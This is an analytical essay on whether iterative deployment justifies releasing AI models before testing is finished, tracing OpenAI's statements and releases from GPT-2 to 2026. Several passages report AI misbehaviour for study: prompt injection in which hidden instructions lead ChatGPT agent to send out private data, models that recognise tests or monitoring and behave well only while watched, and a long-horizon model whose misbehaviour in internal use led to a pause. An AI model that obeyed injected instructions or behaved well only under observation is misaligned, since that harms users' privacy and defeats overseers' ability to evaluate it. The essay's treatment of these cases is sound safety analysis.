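# Iterative deployment as a safety reason for releasing AI before evaluation is complete

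## The argument and its premises

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems and using the lessons of each to make the next one safer. AI developers, especially OpenAI, defend it on safety as well as commercial grounds. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* summarizes the position as "Deployment aids rather than opposes safety." They argue that people use a released model in more ways than any test team can imagine, so a company that withholds its model until every test is complete stays ignorant of many real risks. On this view, the responsible course is to release early and correct the faults that appear.

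The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the kind of decision the argument is meant to justify. OpenAI opened the chatbot to the public for free as a research preview and listed its known faults, including plausible but false answers and occasional compliance with harmful instructions. OpenAI (2022) described the launch as the latest step in its iterative deployment, said that lessons from earlier models such as GPT-3 and Codex had shaped the safeguards, and asked users for feedback on "issues that we are not already aware of". It also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. OpenAI presented users as a source of knowledge that testers could not supply, but did not present its testing as unfinished. Its claim was therefore more modest than the one critics usually attack.

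The reasoning is older than AI. David Collingridge, a writer on technology policy, described a dilemma of control: while a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know its effects, and by the time the effects are plain, society depends on it. Many responses to the dilemma try to predict effects better. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) sets out the alternative of introducing a technology gradually, monitoring its effects and using the findings to improve it. He regards any such introduction as an experiment on society that has to meet conditions, some to ensure that people learn from it and others to protect those exposed. Karl Popper, on whose work he draws, wanted social experiments confined to a limited part of society, whereas OpenAI released ChatGPT to the general public at once.

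### From training to release

A language model normally stops learning before its public release. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers usually train a model, freeze its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), evaluate that fixed version and then deploy it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. Staff first train and test the model in isolated computing environments, then deploy it internally for employees to use in real work, and finally deploy it externally.

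Pre-deployment evaluation examines a model's capabilities and behavior before anyone outside the testing teams uses it. Capability tests usually come first, because their results determine which safeguards the model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the company cannot release a model that reaches the High level of capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding triggered stronger safeguards. A company that has not finished its capability tests therefore does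 not yet know which of its own rules apply.

Engineers then add the safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model cause harm or break its rules, tests whether these safeguards work. This takes time. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers successive snapshots of the model over several months, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

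Some developers also bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four in November 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they can see intermediate versions of models, source code and monitoring systems. Transluce is responsible for finding gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, thinks the arrangement is too narrow. She objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

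Someone then has to decide whether, how and under what conditions the system becomes available (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. A developer may support the decision with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also publishes a system card, which reports the model's safety tests and their results. The deciders have a stake in the decision, because a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

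METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers' policies schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Post-deployment monitoring tracks the released system's use and outputs to find harm and misuse, and rollback lets the developer withdraw the model or return to an earlier version. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for more attention to risks that arise before release, while still calling pre-deployment testing crucial.

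### The weak form and the strong form

Two claims go by the name of iterative deployment, and people on both sides of the debate slide between them.

In the weak form of the argument, a developer finishes its tests, widens access in steps and keeps learning from use. This can include staged release, which means giving one system to a small group first and then to more people. OpenAI (2025) similarly described its Preparedness Framework before the Paris AI summit as grounded in both scientific assessment and iterative deployment. The launch of GPT-5.6 in mid-2026 also looked like a staged release, with roughly 20 organisations reportedly receiving early access to its strongest version, according to IBM's *GPT-5.6 launches, but OpenAI is taking it slow*. However, the launch does not clearly reflect company policy, because the US government had restricted the public release, as the 2026 essay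 *Beware delaying public deployment* records.

In the strong form of the argument, learning from use makes up for unfinished tests. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, came close to this view in the discussion that IBM summarised. He said that, on open-source principles, the best thing to do with a model is to put everything "out in the wild", let everybody discover the true problems and then fix them.

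Evidence for the weak form of the argument is not enough to support the strong form. Suppose a company has a model ready on 1 March with a month of testing still to do. It can release the model now, or finish the tests and release it on 1 April. If it monitors use equally well either way, it can learn much the same from its users, but a month later if it waits. Early release gives the company a month's head start, but it also exposes people to any harm from failures that the remaining tests would have caught, until someone notices them. A finding that users discover things testers miss shows that the head start has some value, but not how much harm early release would cause.

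The strong form of the argument becomes weaker the more that use and testing uncover different failures, because each is then a worse replacement for the other. An expert who tests whether a model will help with biological weapons is looking for something that millions of ordinary conversations may never bring up and that a malicious user has good reason to hide. Finding many unexpected failures after release is therefore a good reason to monitor models, but a poor reason to skip expert testing.

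### Five premises

To get from "use teaches us things" to "release before the tests are done", a defender of the strong form needs all of the following:

1. Tests before release cannot foresee every failure. Experiments that compare test results with behaviour in use bear on this.
2. Real use reveals the failures that tests missed. The evidence is the record of what developers, users and outsiders have found in released systems.
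3. The harm in the meantime is small and the developer can correct it. Incident reports and past rollbacks bear on ordinary harms, and arguments about irreversibility bear on extreme ones.
4. Lessons from this system carry over to the next. Comparisons between successive models put this to the test.
5. Longer testing or a smaller release would not teach the same at less risk. Simulations of use, the results of limited releases and decision models all bear on it.

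Developers' statements show what they claim, and reports of shortened testing show what they did, but neither makes any of the five premises more likely.

The premise that tests miss some dangers is the easiest to defend. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, give four reasons. Test methods are immature and the range of uses is enormous. Some dangers arise only outside the laboratory, where a model meets other systems and hostile people. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. And some harms take time to develop. They add that testing before release may be unable to cover the risks created when people find ways to get more out of a model once it is available. In their invented example, a company raises the number of requests that users may send per hour. Agent programs that used to stall become practical, and a political opposition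 uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company responds by restoring the limit for most customers. O'Brien and colleagues still regard the attention to testing as warranted, but they want developers to prepare for the dangers that tests miss.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, seems to be the best reason to trust use over testing. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. But O'Brien and colleagues raise the possibility that models may be able to recognise monitoring as well as tests. If so, the second premise fails for the same reason that the first holds.

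People also learn little from using a system if they do not know what to look for. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a hypothetical case in which someone builds a cheap fusion generator with an AI system's help, sees it work as promised and shares the plans online without ever asking whether the design could be turned into a bomb. Trial and error gives no warning in this case because nothing goes wrong in the trials. ChatGPT's feedback form has a similar limit. Users can report nonsensical answers, but those whom the model has helped to commit a crime will not report it, and those whom it has subtly misled may not know that there is anything to report.

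The developer can correct the harm only if it still controls the model. O'Brien and colleagues list what it can then do: block particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove capabilities, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. Those options largely disappear with open weights, where the model's parameters are published for download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Even when the developer has full control, customers who have built on a model come to depend on it. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it sets the second premise against the third, because developers learn more from a wide release than from a narrow one but find it harder to reverse. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article about biofuels, observes that the idea of an experiment implies that people can stop it or withdraw. But some harm is irreversible, meaning that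 withdrawing or correcting the system does not undo it.

The premise that lessons carry over from one system to the next assumes that progress is fairly continuous. If each system is a modest step beyond the last, its faults should resemble its predecessor's. OpenAI holds this view of progress, though it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The premise looks weakest after a jump in capability or a change in training method, which is when a developer most needs guidance.

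Even if all of that holds, early release is still a mistake when a developer could learn the same things more safely. Simulating deployment may be one way to do so. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2026) had unreleased OpenAI models answer real conversations that users had held with earlier models. Their forecasts of misbehaviour beat standard tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. The method needs conversations from a previous release, which supports the case for learning from deployment, but it also gives developers another reason to finish testing before the next launch.

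The other candidate is a smaller release. OpenAI itself lists constrained environments and trusted users as options for future models whose risks outweigh their benefits, and so concedes that the fifth premise can fail. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests instead that a release limited to selected partners misses most of what a public one offers, including knowledge of the system's true capabilities, but it presents this as a guess and gives no measurements.

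### Time to adapt, and the spread of benefits

OpenAI gives two other reasons for releasing step by step, and neither depends on finding faults in the model.

One premise is that society needs time to adjust. In its plan for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI generally smarter than humans, OpenAI argues that a gradual transition lets people and institutions see what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. This supports releasing AI in small, visible steps. A month of further testing on each model would not by itself make the transition sudden, provided that the company's unreleased models do not become far more capable than its released ones in the meantime.

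*Beware delaying public deployment* addresses that proviso. It argues that delay could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally, possibly to automate AI research, and the models the public knows about. A large gap could concentrate power and leave society unable to react. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal deployment. This argument doesn't depend on users reporting faults, and a company could follow the recommendation by slowing development and all deployment while it finished its tests. The essay also acknowledges reasons to delay, since delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and public models help rival developers speed up their own research.

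The remaining reason is that wide access spreads the benefits of AI. OpenAI expects it to bring more research, less concentrated power and a broader range of contributors. If so, delaying release postpones these benefits, and a fair decision has to take that into account. But the benefits are only a reason to accept a risk, not evidence that the risk is small or that early release will reduce it. OpenAI wrote that it would significantly alter its approach to continuous deployment if the downsides came to outweigh the upsides.

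## How OpenAI has stated the argument since 2019

Since 2019, OpenAI has defended releasing AI in steps, but the steps have changed. It published GPT-2, an early language model, in successively larger versions. From 2020 it gave customers access to models that stayed on its own computers, and by 2026 it was drawing lessons from use inside the company. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, do not claim in any of the statements below that use can make up for unfinished tests. Anyone who attributes this strong form of the argument to them is inferring it from how the company has behaved or from what it has left vague, especially how much testing is enough.

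### GPT-2, one size at a time

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a passage of text for a page or more. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It published a much smaller version instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could build and publish a similar model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for a discussion.

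The February announcement gave no schedule for releasing the rest. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" that May, in an update that MIT Technology Review described as a change in the company's stance. The purpose was to "give people time to assess the properties of these models", discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the effects of each release.

| 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI did alongside |
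|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Kept back the full model, its training data and its training code |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security, and published samples of the models' output for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | Had four research organisations study this version and the unreleased full model |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model and a program for detecting its text |

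Among OpenAI's partners, researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied whether extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI wrote in August that the partners' findings, or misuse of the version it had just published, could still change its plan to release the largest version.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. It was more inclined to publish because readers had rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. The Middlebury team had shown that the model could write propaganda for four ideologies after further training, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, though it said it could not be aware of every threat. Other developers had already released larger models, so this last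 stage probably revealed little about the danger of withholding or publishing. OpenAI still kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

This is close to the weak form of the argument, except that OpenAI published each version for download and could not withdraw it. It could only decide whether to publish the next size, which works as a safeguard if a small model's behaviour is a fair guide to a larger one's.

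*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, describes the GPT-2 release as an attempt to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It recommends that outsiders audit a model during a staged release, and that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. Otherwise, auditors may fear losing their access if they report something unflattering.

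The delay had drawbacks too. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) gives the example of a doctor at Imperial College London who adapted GPT-2 within 24 hours to write accurate scientific abstracts, and who could have done so months earlier if OpenAI had released the whole model at once. Holding back the full version also made it harder for independent researchers to evaluate it. The fast.ai essay *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made the case for release because its author thought that side had received little thoughtful attention, but it did not claim that OpenAI should have published.

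Some other developers also staged their releases. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Grover, a similar model, and studied how to detect its output while withholding the larger versions. OpenAI listed them and the AI company Hugging Face among the teams that had explicitly adopted staged release. Stability AI tried a variant in 2022, offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights after 12 days. It also estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. A staged release allows time for that research only if the developer can keep the model secure.

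### The 2022 post on misuse

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API, which let outside software send requests to the model on OpenAI's own computers. Because customers did not download the model, OpenAI could see how they used it and cut off their access if necessary.

Two years later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) claimed that deployment had taught the company about safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone". The main evidence it gives is that people misused GPT-3 in ways OpenAI had not expected, or had not expected to be so common. The claim is plausible, but it compares deployment with research that never leads to a release. OpenAI also credited its approach with reducing harm compared with "a more hands-off approach". Neither comparison shows what OpenAI would have lost by completing more tests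 before each launch.

OpenAI's approach still began with an analysis of the risks before deployment, using safety evaluations and red teaming. The company then gave a model to a small group of users, ran pilots of unfamiliar uses and reviewed incidents afterwards. It aimed to learn as much as possible at small scale and apply the lessons before any larger launch. Wide access also depended on good monitoring, since OpenAI ended its waiting list for the API only once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

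The company also put limits on the argument that its later statements mostly omit. In a footnote, it warned that other developers should not necessarily copy the approach, and that some models benefit more than others from study before deployment. Lead author Miles Brundage and his co-authors also expected that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, at the cost of immediate profit, which is a reason to lengthen testing as capabilities grow.

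### "Planning for AGI and beyond" and Scott Alexander's objection

Altman's "Planning for AGI and beyond", published in February 2023, set out OpenAI's plan for artificial general intelligence. The 2022 post had dealt with customers misusing language models, but this one dealt with a technology that might one day threaten human existence. Altman wanted to deploy less powerful versions first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. If nobody has run a weaker system before the first very powerful one, there may be no chance to learn from a mistake.

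Altman wrote that most expert forecasts about AI had been wrong, which made planning in a vacuum very difficult, so a tight cycle of learning and correction was better. He also wanted society to work out what it wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". This second reason weakens as AI improves, because the stakes are low only while the systems are weak.

Altman accepted this up to a point. He promised more caution as OpenAI's systems approached AGI, and said he might change the plan in response to harms such as help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and an accelerating, unsafe race between developers. But he did not say how large these harms would have to be, or who would decide. He was clearer about testing. He wanted developers to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and he wanted public standards for when to release or withdraw a model.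 But he also listed open-sourcing as one way to promote wider use, although a developer cannot withdraw a model once it is open-sourced.

Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, argued that a developer that really wanted a gradual transition would release a system, wait until society had fully adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought that nobody had even partially adapted to any of these, and that OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it was not building everything in secret and releasing it all at once.

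Alexander had not asked OpenAI why it was moving so fast, but he reconstructed three arguments from debates he had heard. In each, OpenAI would give up time now to gain more valuable time later.

The race argument begins with the idea that safety researchers learn more from advanced systems than from crude ones. Suppose the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones. They can use that lead only once, by slowing down until their rivals catch up. Slowing down now would give researchers two more years to work out how to stop chatbots from using bad language, while waiting until dangerous systems are about to appear would give them two more years to work on those. On this argument, the careful developers should hurry now and slow down later. Alexander doubted that anyone could keep such a lead. DeepMind had thought it was building one, but OpenAI caught up, and within months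 of OpenAI's own advances several competitors had comparable language models and image generators.

The compute argument concerns the time between AI somewhat smarter than people and AI far beyond them. Safety researchers want this period to be long so they can study the weaker AI and perhaps get its help. If developers have already found the easy improvements in algorithms, further progress depends on ever larger computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Otherwise, a moderately superhuman system might find those improvements itself and jump ahead on existing hardware, so it is better for developers to find them early. Alexander did not rebut this argument separately, but he doubted its premise that it was worth giving up a lot of time now to gain a little later. The safety researchers he had spoken to already had plenty of work to do on existing models. One told him that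 the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on, but no longer did.

According to the fire-alarm argument, a frightening but limited accident would bring governments and companies together to deal with the danger, and it would be better for this to happen five years before the most dangerous systems arrived than five months before. Going faster now might lengthen that interval. Alexander questioned whether people would respond as the plan requires. A government might ignore the crisis or make it worse, and the companies might use their lead to sell lucrative products instead of working on safety as intended.

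These arguments are mostly about how fast to develop AI. Even if all three are right, they give little support to the strong form of iterative deployment, because a company can usually continue its research while it finishes testing the model it has already built. The fire-alarm argument comes closest to supporting early release, since people may have to encounter a system before it can alarm them. But they would then be learning from the harm itself, which OpenAI does not defend in any of these statements.

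Alexander nevertheless welcomed the plan's commitments and suggested that OpenAI specify what would trigger them. The Preparedness Framework later did this for some severe risks, but it does not specify when society has adapted enough for the next release.

### "A limit to what we can learn in a lab"

*Our approach to AI safety*, published on 5 April 2023, is OpenAI's plainest account of why testing cannot be sufficient. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse the technology. But the document is also one of the statements furthest from the strong form of the argument. In it, OpenAI promised to test any new system rigorously before release, and to release it gradually to a "steadily broadening group of people". It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training, and thought that later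 systems might need longer. It also called for regulation to ensure that developers carried out such evaluations, and for global governance so that no one would cut corners to get ahead.

The six months are also relevant to Alexander's objection. GPT-4 was already available to paying ChatGPT users when OpenAI wrote this, so the model must have finished training by early October 2022, before ChatGPT opened to the public. Anything people learned from ChatGPT came too late for that training, but OpenAI did use answers that ChatGPT's users had flagged as incorrect to improve GPT-4's accuracy. OpenAI therefore learned from ChatGPT while it was already preparing GPT-4, rather than waiting until it had learned all it could from ChatGPT.

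The definition of rigorous testing remained open. After Altman testified in May 2023, US senators asked him for a specific list of the tests that a model must pass before deployment. Altman (2023) replied that OpenAI was constantly refining how it made deployment decisions, and described its approach at the time, which used a wide range of capability and safety evaluations. Revising tests as models change is reasonable, but if the required tests keep changing, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company has finished them.

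### Continuous progress and the dispute over GPT-2

Until 2025, OpenAI argued mainly that foresight is limited. That year, *How we think about safety and alignment* added a theory of how AI progresses. OpenAI used to expect a discontinuous moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers could learn little from current systems about the later, transformative one, and could at best practice for it by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI cited its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as an example of this caution. It now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

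OpenAI's claim that deployment aids safety therefore depends on "the continuous world view", the view that AI will progress steadily rather than in a sudden jump. OpenAI observed that people who expected a sudden jump saw the ChatGPT launch as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as an opportunity to learn.

OpenAI's own products make the condition look doubtful. When it published the text, OpenAI was releasing models that reason at length before they answer, which it called a "new paradigm" and wanted to study through real use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, listed GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among several plausible discontinuities in AI capabilities. He expected more, including some that would make existing safety methods stop working. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told *Fortune*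 that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, and that OpenAI had not convinced him its future systems would differ so little from one another.

Mowshowitz still supported iterative deployment for current models, with suitable precautions, as long as developers used it partly to learn when to stop. He also thought OpenAI had missed the main effects of releasing ChatGPT, which were to set off a surge of spending on AI and to turn OpenAI into a product company. Those effects would have followed whether or not progress was continuous. In 2023, Altman had at least named accelerating an unsafe race as a possible downside.

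In the sharpest dispute, Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision, accused the company of rewriting its history. He said the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. Brundage said none of this had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

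He was more worried about what the new account would justify. He thought it put the burden of proof on anyone with a concern, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger; "otherwise, just keep shipping". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. OpenAI's page now says it "initially" didn't release GPT-2, a word missing from the version that Mowshowitz quoted, but its explanation for the delay is unchanged.

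Brundage is right about the reasons OpenAI gave at the time. Its three GPT-2 posts from 2019 discuss disinformation, spam, bias and impersonation, and none mentions AGI. He is mostly right about the process too, although OpenAI didn't announce the stages until May. OpenAI did say it hoped the exercise would help "developers of future powerful models", which sounds like a rehearsal and gives its version some support. But a company can rehearse for later systems without expecting them to arrive in one leap.

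The 2025 text implies that the caution was excessive. The absence of known misuse suggests that the danger was small, but OpenAI did not know that in February 2019, and it released the smaller versions partly to find out. Mowshowitz defended the decision on these grounds. He overstated OpenAI's control when he added that it could have turned the model off, since people had already downloaded the smaller versions. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the original announcement, was more sceptical of such forecasts in a 2024 essay that Willison excerpted. He thought that well-founded predictions of AI risks would come true at some point, but that forecasters had a poor record of judging when, at what scale and how severely, which is a problem for anyone who bases present policy on them.

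Other critics read the 2025 text as a defence of releasing models untested. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of OpenAI, told Nolan that it was an excuse to "dump stuff in the real world" when the company should first make sure in a closed environment that it is safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted that learning from products in use also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. This commercial interest is a reason to check the argument but does not refute it. Marcus's reading goes beyond the text, in which OpenAI commits to assessments before and after deployment and to acting before risks fully materialise. Brundage's objection is harder to answer, because a company can complete every planned test, get an inconclusive result and release the model on the grounds that nobody has proved it dangerous.

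### ChatGPT agent: warnings to users

Altman came closer to the strong form of the argument on 17 July 2025, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses websites, runs code and carries out tasks for its user. PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent* (2025) quotes a post in which he wrote that "in the spirit of iterative deployment" the company would warn users heavily and leave them free to act carefully. He said he would not use the agent for high-stakes tasks or with much personal information "until we have a chance to study and improve it in the wild". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*, he also thought it important to begin "learning from contact with reality", and hoped that people would adopt such tools slowly while OpenAI got better at measuring and reducing the risks.

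OpenAI planned to do some of the measurement after the release but did much of it beforehand. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on the day of the launch, reported test results and described safeguards. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as High in biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It had also tested for prompt injection, the danger that most worried Altman, in which an attacker hides instructions on a web page or in an email to make the agent misbehave. In one set of difficult cases, the instructions told the agent to find private data and send it out. The agent resisted in 67% of these cases, compared with 75% for Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, running on the o3 model.

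These figures describe the model without the safeguards around it. OpenAI also had the agent ask for confirmation before important actions, restricted its network access and disabled its memory of earlier conversations. It said it might revisit some of these restrictions, in one case partly based on what it learned from deployment. The launch is a poor example of releasing first and testing later, because OpenAI already knew of a serious weakness and judged that the other safeguards and the warnings covered it well enough.

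The warnings may be the weakest part of that judgement. The Decoder pointed out that with hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, there would almost certainly be victims. According to The Decoder, Altman has since told developers that he resolved not to give Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, full access to his computer, but gave in after two hours. He expected others to do the same because the agents are convenient and seldom fail, even though the failures may be catastrophic. If he is right, a developer cannot count on users to adopt agents slowly and carefully while it studies the risks.

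### Pairing tests with limited use

A year later OpenAI described what it had learned from a model that can work on a problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff observed misbehaviour that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers must pair testing with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back. It also wrote that tests before deployment "remain essential".

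OpenAI had already described much of this in 2022, including starting with a small group of users. But it then treated monitoring and small-scale trials as parts of its own approach, and warned other developers not to assume that the approach would suit them. By 2026 it had made both practices requirements, and it gave the new reason that failures missed by tests may do more damage as models take on longer and more complex tasks. By this reasoning, the limits of testing are a reason to restrict deployment more, rather than to deploy earlier.

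OpenAI also used the word "deployment" for a trial limited to its own staff. The trial exposed some unexpected failures. OpenAI turned them into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause it. It then restored access, still to a limited group inside the company. An internal trial does not give society time to adapt or spread the benefits of AI, as OpenAI had wanted deployment to do. But it can reveal some unexpected failures without a public release, which weakens the case for releasing a model early to find them.

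## Reports of shortened testing and the reasons developers gave

Some suspect that developers act on the strong form of the argument, mainly because of their conduct in five releases in 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, deep research, GPT-4.1 and o3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Critics variously object that a company rushed its tests, launched a model while some tests were still running, or finished testing on time but published the results late. Only launching with tests still running puts the strong form into practice, and it is the hardest to prove because outsiders rarely know which tests a company had planned.

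### What developers had promised to do first

In July 2023, OpenAI, Google and other developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI promised to test new versions of its technology rigorously, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal. The companies also promised to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google agreed that these reports would include its safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests of its "fitness for deployment".

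Google accepted a voluntary G7 code with similar terms that October. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they assessed risks and how governments, academics and other outsiders were involved. The companies could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the public benefit, but they were supposed to share those details with their home governments.

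The passages Nolan and Kahn quote give no deadline for the report. A company that publishes its report weeks after a launch can therefore claim to have kept its commitment, as Google later did. But testing whether a model is fit to deploy makes little sense after it has been deployed, so the tests should come before the launch even if the report is published later.

OpenAI's own rules were clearer about the order of testing and release. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company scored a model's risks before and after adding safeguards. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, the company could release a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. It could keep developing a model that scored "high", but not release it. OpenAI needed results from the severe-risk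 tests to apply this rule, so the rule excluded the strong form for those risks.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, made it easier to finish the required tests quickly. Before deployment, every model the policy covers must go through scalable evaluations, which are automated tests with preset warning scores. Deep dives, which can include expert red teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations, check whether the automated results are reliable. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model needs a deep dive, and if the scores stay below the warning level, it can recommend that OpenAI take no further action. OpenAI can therefore follow its own rules even if no expert has probed a model in depth. The company explained that it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep pace. It also promises to publish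 results for major deployments, but sets no deadline.

A footnote in the same policy limits how far OpenAI can rely on learning from use. The company calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but accepts that for new risks of severe harm it may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in the policy saying that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm the rival's release rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The clause concerns the level of safeguards and does not permit OpenAI to skip tests.

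Developers now also have legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks of severe harm, including incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. As under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must run automated evaluations and have sufficient safeguards in place before deployment. The company also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that judgement might no longer hold.

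OpenAI thinks many dangers of harmful manipulation, such as covert influence campaigns, are "best addressed" through measures like post-deployment monitoring rather than by evaluating the model before release. It had already removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying the risk did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Relying on monitoring makes some sense here, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts and audiences that a test of the model alone does not include. But OpenAI does not apply this reasoning to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or to loss of control over a model. For those risks, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

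### GPT-4o: severe-risk tests in one week

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework. That July, the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

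The Post relied on three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, but a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the evaluations took place within one week. He disagreed with the Post's sources that this was inadequate, saying that the team had enough time to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". He denied that the team had skimped on the tests, but said that this was "just not the best way to do it" and that OpenAI was rethinking its whole approach. Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, said that OpenAI had not cut corners and would allocate more time in future.

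The representative also said that in the weeks before the launch, the team held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready as soon as the model was, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, he and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had agreed that if the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

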